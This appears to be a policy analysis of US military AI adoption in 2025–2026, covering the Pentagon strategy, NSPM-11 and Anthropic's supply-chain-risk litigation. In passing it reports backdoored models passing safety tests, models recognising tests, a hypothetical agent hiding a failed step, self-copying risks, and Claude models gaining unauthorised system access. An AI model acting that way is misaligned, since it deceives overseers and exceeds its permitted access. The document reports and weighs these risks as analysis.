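The framework had weaknesses. It set no maximum error rate, and "sufficiently" tested was open to wide interpretation. The officer who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting AI. The practices became compulsory only on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so his administration never had to enforce them.

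### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy addressed to the Pentagon's commanders and senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy includes seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Agent Network therefore brings AI into planning documents in the narrow sense, meaning the plans for fighting a particular campaign.

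In the strategy's best-known sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Several orders put this ranking into practice.

Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Biden had also used a 30-day limit, but he wanted the Energy Department to be able to finish an initial evaluation of a model's nuclear and radiological knowledge within 30 days of receiving it. Hegseth's limit still allows testing, since developers test their models before release and a company could give the Pentagon early access. But an office that discovers a problem on day 25 is under pressure to deploy by the deadline and has no equivalent order to wait.

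Hegseth also wrote of eliminating "blockers to" data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. Read generously, this means removing whatever delays testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing itself among the obstacles. His speech that week was no clearer. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying that barriers in these areas were now "operational risks" and reported that he had created a "barrier removal SWAT team".

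The formal version of that team is a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements". It cannot waive requirements set by Congress, such as the assessment framework due in 2027. But Hegseth made no exception for the Pentagon's own rules, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09 or the AI test manual. Unlike Biden's officials, he did not require written justifications for waivers, limits on how long they last, or publication of their number.

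The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, was responsible for setting up the board. Under Directive 3000.09, his office also helps approve autonomous weapons and turn the AI principles into testable requirements. It now oversees the CDAO as well. One official therefore has authority over much of the Pentagon's AI adoption, some of its safety requirements and the body that can waive them.

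Hegseth also ordered metrics for deployment speed, use and "mission impact", and said that future funding would depend mainly on the last two. *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, an article in the security policy magazine Inkstick, argues that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is slightly overstated, because the CDAO could define mission impact to include accuracy. But Hegseth did not ask for a metric of errors, and a manager whose budget depends on heavy use has little reason to report a fault that would reduce use.

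Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he also redefined Responsible AI to mean models that answer truthfully, without ideological "tuning", and come without company policies that limit lawful military uses. He ordered "any lawful use" language for AI contracts to prevent such limits. Truthfulness is a useful safety property, but the passage omits reliability and the ability to switch a system off, both central to the 2020 principles. Developers use much the same training methods to change a model's political slant as to make it honest or obedient, so an official who treated all such training as ideological would be rejecting the main tools for making a model follow orders.

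Hegseth left the five principles in place, and Directive 3000.09 still applied them to weapons. But he told the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy.

### What does "imperfect alignment" mean?

CNAS notes that Hegseth did not define alignment, and relies on the CDAO's September 2024 glossary of AI terms for the Pentagon's meaning. The glossary defines alignment as a measure of whether AI models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs", a definition the CDAO took from a keyword list for a Google-led benchmark. The glossary also defines an "alignment problem" as a case in which AI responses do not match "human moral or aesthetic preferences", citing a popular book by Brian Christian.

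Researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the objectives its designers or operators intend. The CDAO's first definition overlaps with this, since operators' preferences are human preferences. Its second definition makes alignment sound like a matter of taste or morals. The fault in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's hypothetical targeting aid is more practical, since it learned to prefer low-value targets because they were easy to confirm and so did the wrong job.

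The CDAO's lexicon reinforces the difference by putting adversarial examples and data poisoning under "Security" and alignment under "AI Ethics and Governance". Now that the Secretary has called for less idealism, officials can more easily dismiss a problem labeled as ethics than one labeled as security.

A third possibility is that Hegseth meant projects should go ahead before every department agrees. Elsewhere in the strategy, he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only in the ordinary sense of fitting in with a plan or an order.

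| Meaning of alignment | What the Pentagon would be accepting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research meaning | Systems that sometimes pursue an objective nobody intended | A planning agent that hides a failed step so that its plan scores well |
| CDAO lexicon | Models whose answers do not match people's preferences or values | A chatbot whose tone or moral judgements officers dislike |
| Ordinary office meaning | Projects that start before all offices agree | A drone trial that begins while two departments still dispute the budget |

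Hegseth was most likely using "alignment" loosely to mean safety problems in general. The surrounding paragraph is about AI, "alignment" is the standard term among the companies whose models the Pentagon buys, and CNAS took the sentence to be about AI systems. The second meaning would make the sentence fairly mild and the third would make it harmless, but both are less likely.

Even then, the sentence does not specify how much misalignment is acceptable. No current model is perfectly aligned, so anyone who uses one already accepts some misalignment. The difficult decision is how much to accept in a particular job, and the strategy gives no guidance on that to an official deciding whether to delay a targeting agent. Alignment reached the first level of the four-level scale in January 2026, but only as a risk that the Pentagon should be more willing to take.

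### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, Trump issued *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), which binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It rests on four "pillars".

- *Adoption:* agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".
- *Adaptation:* they should start from commercial or open-source AI and choose from a range of suppliers.
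- *Assurance:* they must ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must test it.
- *Accountability:* commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The safety language returned in the third pillar, and some of it is better than what came before. Trump restored "robustness", a word the Pentagon had dropped from its reliability principle in 2020, and defined it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

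The word "alignment" does not appear. The nearest term is steerability, the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to the research meaning of alignment, without the lexicon's references to morals or taste. Steerability differs from alignment, though, because engineers may be able to train a model towards a new objective without knowing whether it has adopted that objective or has only learned to score well. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which matters most when steering has failed.

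Because these definitions apply to a duty, they bring robustness and a version of alignment to the second level of uptake for national security AI in general. But the duty is to assure that systems are *designed* to have these qualities, which is weaker than showing that they have them. How much weaker depends on the testing, most of which Trump left to later documents.

| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
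|---|---|---|
| A governance policy for AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September 2026 |
| A roadmap for computing power, which should include an AI test range | White House science and budget officials, with the Pentagon and others | 3 September 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation | The Pentagon, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
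| A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The same officials, with three civilian departments | 3 October 2026 |
| Research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | All the agencies | None |

(Trump also ordered the overdue update of Directive 3000.09.)

Standard test methods would be valuable because they could make results comparable across agencies. But the wording of the orders leans towards security. The NSA specialises in electronic spying and cybersecurity, and the stated aim of the joint strategy is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. A system can have all three even if its model has learned the wrong objective. Two White House officials will review the test methods, which will then be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether they cover misalignment.

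The test range could fill part of this gap if it imitates military networks well enough that models cannot easily distinguish a test from real work. CNAS had recommended environments of this kind ten weeks earlier, but that timing does not show that its paper influenced the order. The range and the research both depend on funding from Congress, so the memorandum alone had not brought either to the third level.

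A single sentence near the middle of NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The next table compares the practical rules.

| | Framework, October 2024 | Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for use | Realistic tests confirm that a high-impact system works as intended | None stated; new models within 30 days of release | All AI designed to meet four qualities, with testing |
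| When to leave a system unused | If it fails the tests, or if its benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Waivers | In writing, for up to a year, with an annual public count | Board may waive any non-statutory requirement | No process for waiving the assurance duties |
| List of banned and high-impact uses | Yes | No | Only broad bans, such as on censorship and unlawful surveillance |

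Trump did not mention Hegseth's strategy, but he ordered the Secretary to update all relevant policies to match NSPM-11 once the new guidance was out, and a president's memorandum outranks a Secretary's. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that officials may no longer accept poor steerability in exchange for speed, though another could reply that the first pillar requires speed just as firmly.

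### How outsiders judged the change

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives two reasons for scrapping NSM-25, claiming that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. The first complaint has some basis, since Biden's framework told chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance, and its procedures would have taken staff time. The second is hard to support from the text, because Biden had told agencies to promote competition and make it easier for inexperienced companies to bid.

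*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who gave mixed assessments of the memo. Horowitz, who oversaw policy on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, saw more continuity than change. He wrote that the memo's emphasis on human responsibility and the chain of command matches what experts from both parties have long recommended. He saw credibility as the main problem, because an accountability system works only if the people running it respect institutional checks, and he doubted that this White House would convince people that it did.

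Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, was more positive, reading the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. The government depends on models it did not build and cannot replicate, so it needs its own way to check them. Nguyen also saw a shift from voluntary testing at a civilian standards body to testing inside the national security agencies. That shift is smaller than it sounds, because NSM-25 had already made each agency responsible for evaluating the AI it wanted to use. Nguyen urged Congress to protect the assurance measures from the next change of president by writing them into law and funding independent evaluation.

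The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was the harshest critic. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that Trump had removed a framework of concrete steps and told agencies little about how to meet the goals that remained. EPIC was writing mainly about civil rights, and noted that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens" although the law also protects many noncitizens. Its main criticism applies equally to technical safety, because NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the 2024 framework, which an engineer could use as a checklist.

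Trump rescinded the old rules immediately but set later deadlines for the new ones, so agencies had goals without procedures for at least some weeks. Horowitz's claim of continuity is therefore stronger for the goals of the two memorandums than for the rules that implement them. The White House could answer that the governance policy due in September would supply the details, since EPIC published its criticism four days after the memorandum, before anyone could have written that policy.

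### Implementation up to December 2026

The Pentagon adopted AI quickly. More than two million people used GenAI.mil in one week, according to a Pentagon figure reported in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the three million people Hegseth wanted to reach. The CDAO reports that it has launched Agent Network with the command responsible for the Indo-Pacific and plans to deploy the first targeting agents within a year. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that US Central Command used a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, in combat operations during Operation Epic Fury, through a software platform called the Maven Smart System.

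Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes new guidance called "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that in August the administration was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". The measures may work well, but outsiders cannot judge how far they have been adopted. A bipartisan Senate bill would require more reporting. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October that the bill covers commercial frontier models already in use, though its guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary.

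Public information became harder to get in November, when the CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders and its website was redesigned. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) asked the Pentagon to share the kind of information the CDAO used to provide.

The largest new plan is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced at a Marine Corps base on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up its own component.

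The command does not fully exist yet. A new combatant command like this one needs authority from Congress, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that its start-up money was to come from a budget bill that might not pass. The planning team's memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, gives the team until 31 December to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. If Congress does not act, the team expects Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The team's leader, Owen West, is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which wrote the Pentagon's first practical guidelines on Responsible AI.

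Besides speed and quantity, the command's approved mission calls for winning "the cost exchange", which means spending less on an attack than the enemy spends to stop it. The mission doesn't mention reliability, but it is only one sentence long and leaves out most things. Cheap weapons could make thorough testing easier. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial destroys a $2,000 drone, the hardware costs $6 million, compared with $6 billion for a $2 million missile. The saving disappears if engineers change the software every few weeks and have to restart the trials.

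### Is delay the greater risk?

In an article on defence buying, CFR quotes Hegseth's case for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A failed purchase wastes money, but troops may die if they lack the equipment they need. CFR argues that when the United States had an unchallenged lead, its main risks were overspending and buying faster than the services could absorb, but that falling behind is now a much greater risk. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael believes the Pentagon has long used too little AI.

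The case for speed has some historical support. CNAS recalls that in 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot air-defence battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. GAO found in 1992 that the Army had written a correction before the attack, but the correction did not reach Dhahran until the day after. Better testing might have caught the error, but faster delivery would have given the battery corrected software in time.

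Another good argument for speed is that newer models can be safer than the ones they replace. In one of OpenAI's tests, prompt injections succeeded about one-eighteenth as often against GPT-6 Astra as against the older model. A rule that kept the older model in service for another six months would have prolonged its greater vulnerability to these attacks. Some of the newest models' apparent improvement in behaviour may not carry over to real use, because they are also the best at recognising tests, but slow approval still carries safety risks.

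Whether a particular test is worth the delay depends on a few quantities. Suppose that each day of delay costs c, that the test takes t days, and that it has a probability q of finding a serious fault that would otherwise reach users. If the fault does harm h per day and would stay in use for T days before someone corrected it, the test is worthwhile when

q × h × T > c × t

A hypothetical tool provides 100 units of benefit a day, so delaying it for a ten-day test loses 1,000 units. The test has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm a day. If users would notice and fix the fault in three days, the test prevents 150 units of harm on average, and the Pentagon should deploy the tool at once. If the fault would stay hidden for 90 days, the test prevents 4,500 units on average, and the Pentagon should wait. The test breaks even if the fault would last 20 days.

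Hegseth's sentence implies that the right-hand side is always larger. Whether it is depends on what rivals are doing, how much harm failures cause, and how fast the Pentagon can correct them.

#### Rivals' progress

A short delay matters if an opponent is close behind and can turn a small technical lead into a military one. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* noticed that the government's strategy assumes a technical lead will become a military one. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that rivals can copy much of what a publicly released frontier model does by studying its answers, without breaking into a Pentagon network. If so, deploying a model three weeks earlier does little to preserve the lead in models. Supporters of speed can reply that when everyone has similar models, the advantage goes to whoever learns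 to use them first.

Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, some of their apparent progress may be systems that will fail in combat, and matching their pace would mean making the same mistakes. CNAS expects the country that can deploy reliable systems to gain the decisive advantage.

In September the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for slower AI development by telling Graham's audience that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." That is a strong reply to anyone who wants the United States alone to stop building advanced models, but a weak one to a request for three weeks of testing before deployment, because such testing would not disarm anyone. The Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) shows how prominent the wider dispute had become that month.

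Much of the delay that Hegseth complained about also has nothing to do with safety tests. If the Pentagon cut two months from contracting and network approvals, it could add three weeks of testing and still deploy the model more than a month earlier. CFR favours taking more risk but warns that reform will fail if it undermines the testing that shows whether new equipment works.

#### The cost of failures

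Most errors on GenAI.mil probably do little harm, because a person can correct a bad summary or a clumsy memo. But if two million people use the system in a week and one in 10,000 of them acts on a harmful error, 200 people will have done so that week. Their errors may also have the same cause, since everyone is using the same few models. Trump's order to buy from several suppliers reduces the danger of shared errors, so in this respect the policy of rapid adoption is also good safety practice.

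Errors are much more harmful in targeting agents, because a wrong strike can kill civilians or friendly troops and may start an escalation that nobody can reverse. No reasonable weight on speed justifies the same testing period for both uses. Biden's framework therefore set stricter conditions for high-impact systems, but Hegseth's 30-day target makes no such distinction.

#### The ability to correct them

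Hegseth wants user feedback "within days not years" and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This is the strategy's best safeguard, and it works when users can see that something has gone wrong. A logistics officer soon learns that spare parts went to the wrong port, but an analyst may never learn that a destroyed building was not a command post, particularly if the same model selected the target and wrote the damage assessment.

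Misalignment tends to be the slow case. CNAS describes experiments in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. CNAS also identifies two failures that may be impossible to undo. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, and a model that helps to build its successors could pass its faults on to them. T in the formula then has no upper limit, so even a small chance of finding such a fault would justify a long test.

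Correction also needs someone with the authority and means to act. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael gives developers much of the duty to protect their models against misuse. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* describes his threat to use export controls and other powers against companies that refuse to work with the government. Under NSPM-11, however, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects users from surprise changes during an operation, but a developer who discovers a dangerous fault has to wait for an official to approve the repair.

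The Pentagon can measure that waiting time. Hegseth has ordered the CDAO to track how quickly new models reach users, and the office could also track how long the Pentagon takes to detect a faulty model, withdraw it and restore the previous one. If this took a few hours, the case for deploying within 30 days would be strong even for some fairly risky uses.

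## What happens when AI developers object to a military use?

The Pentagon buys its frontier models from private companies, so a company that doubts its model can object before any military test office has examined it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Within a week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

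### The contracts of 2025

Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also made agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer, each with the same ceiling. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

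Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human intentions, running software that can intervene when it detects harmful activity, and making customers accept a usage policy. The monitoring software on Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy was purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce it with software or see what the Pentagon did with the model. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger while they were in force, and during that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

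### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required similar language in AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. According to PPC Land, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that about 98 to 99% of uses were still allowed.

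Anthropic's two remaining objections had different grounds. It opposed mass domestic surveillance because it thought the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered personal data. More capable models would make that problem worse. Its objection to autonomous weapons was technical, and better models could remove it. Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the weapons also need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

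Two days earlier, Hegseth had given Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It might instead compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry in the national interest. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger while the second treated Claude as essential. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's "best and final" offer. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

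### What evidence did each side give about reliability?

Anthropic mostly supported its objection with its own judgement. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails from December to March. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company said this understanding was based on training and testing Claude. But neither Amodei's public statement nor Lin's account of the emails gives an error rate, a result on military data, or a level of reliability at which Anthropic would withdraw the objection.

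Such evidence need not have required many trials, because showing that a failure rate is above a limit can take far fewer trials than showing that it is below. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more failures in 300 independent trials would be about 0.4%, so three failures would be strong evidence that the model was not good enough. The difficulty for Anthropic was making the trials realistic, since it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. According to Amodei, the company offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

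The Pentagon offered even less evidence about whether Claude would work in an autonomous weapon. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that other suppliers had never raised them. The other suppliers' silence does not show that their models, or Claude, would work in a weapon. Lin's account of the facts includes no Pentagon trial of Claude in an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could reply that it did not need a trial yet, because permission to use a model does not commit it to doing so, and Directive 3000.09 would still require tests before fielding.

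Michael instead used unpredictability as an argument against the supplier. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, he warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. The evidence on drift went against him, because nobody disputed that a deployed copy of Claude stays fixed until someone replaces it. A fixed model can still perform worse under distribution shift, but that is caused by a change in conditions, not by interference from the supplier.

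The worry about hidden behaviour was more serious than the Pentagon's own evidence showed. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model, and that the record did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden bias. Anthropic's own researchers had shown one possible reason in their experiments, where models passed standard safety tests despite being trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. But this problem affects every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

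Anthropic had cited unreliability as a reason not to use Claude in autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, judges considered much the same weakness as a reason to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

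Independent research gives some indirect support to Anthropic's claim that its models were not ready to choose and attack targets unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of AI agents had improved much less than their accuracy. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Neither finding involved a weapon. Anthropic was probably right, but the public still has no direct measurement of how far from ready its models were.

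### Who should decide?

Trump and Hegseth based their case on democratic authority. Commanders answer through the chain of command to an elected president and Congress, while nobody elects the head of a technology company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

The Pentagon also made the practical argument that a commander using models from four companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would have to remember in combat which model allowed what. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, that arrangement would be useless against a missile two minutes away.

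Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts another episode that Michael cited, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The episode made Michael seriously doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

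Anthropic argued that a developer knows best how its model fails and has to answer for the product it sells. Amodei wrote that the company would "not knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Equipment suppliers also state the conditions in which their products are safe, such as an engine's maximum temperature, and a limit on autonomous weapons could serve the same purpose for a model. But an engine maker can show test data for its limit, and the air force can decide to exceed it in an emergency. Anthropic published no such data and wanted a prohibition. It also knew much less than the Pentagon about the targets, the terrain and the enemy.

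Much of the argument confused a supplier's power to switch off a fielded system with its power to refuse to sell a product for a particular purpose. A supplier that can switch off a system in the middle of a battle endangers the people relying on it, and the Pentagon was right to rule this out. But a customer who is refused a sale finds out in advance and can go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another company and offered to help with the transition. No one disputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model.

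The remaining disagreement was about whether the government should require a supplier to permit every lawful use. That standard is weak on safety because a lawful use can still be unreliable. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no maximum error rate for a target-recognition system. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, but it is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive parts of it.

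If Anthropic was right about its models and the directive's tests work well, Claude would fail those tests, so a contractual ban would not block any use the Pentagon would otherwise allow. The ban would make a difference only if the tests were poor, rushed or waived. How valuable the ban seems therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the Pentagon's own checks.

### The designation and the two court cases

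Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The scope he described was much narrower than that of Hegseth's 27 February post, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amodei also announced that the company would sue.

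The company filed two cases because, as Lawfare noted, the Pentagon had invoked two supply-chain laws. The laws define supply-chain risk differently, so the courts could reach opposite results.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, first enacted after concern in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
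| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Also manipulation that denies a product's function, which the majority read as needing no bad motive |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Effect | Overturns this designation and entitles Anthropic to an injunction against the wider bans | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

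Lin blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also gave several reasons to doubt that Hegseth feared sabotage. Michael wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael supplied it while also negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

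The Pentagon also changed its account of the technical danger. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, the Pentagon dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain harmful changes. Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and noted that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

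The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial risk to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote in September that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. On the free-speech claim, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

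The majority's reasoning on training could matter for safety work at every developer. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon has to install new versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. The majority did not question Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. All developers shape their models this way, including when they train them to refuse dangerous requests. On this reading, a developer that trains its models and openly insists on a limit on military use may be a supply-chain risk even if nobody suspects it of deceit.

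Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 law show that "manipulate" means deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements suggested a narrower purpose. The majority would answer that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the earlier law but "any person" in the 2018 one.

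On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force while the request is pending. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

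### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use of its models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes part of the contract. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. The clauses on weapons and reliability are short.

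| Published clause | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | The permission the Pentagon wanted, with a reference to safety | Which protocols count |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | A contractual promise to follow existing limits | Cases in which no such rule requires human control |
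| No taking over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | The same promise for other decisions | Decisions for which those authorities require no approval |
| Rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, under Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023 | A testing duty tied to a dated text | The failure rate that counts as passing |

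The second clause is weaker than Anthropic's ban. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a weapon that passed the directive's reviews could comply with the clause. The testing clause is more useful because it gives a commercial partner grounds to object if the Pentagon skips the tests.

OpenAI says its contract locks in the laws and policies on autonomous weapons that applied at signing, so a later change could not loosen the limits. The date in the testing clause supports this, but the clause on human control has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that "Department policy" means whatever policy is current. OpenAI also added stricter wording on domestic surveillance on 2 March, which shows that the Pentagon was willing to negotiate some specific limits.

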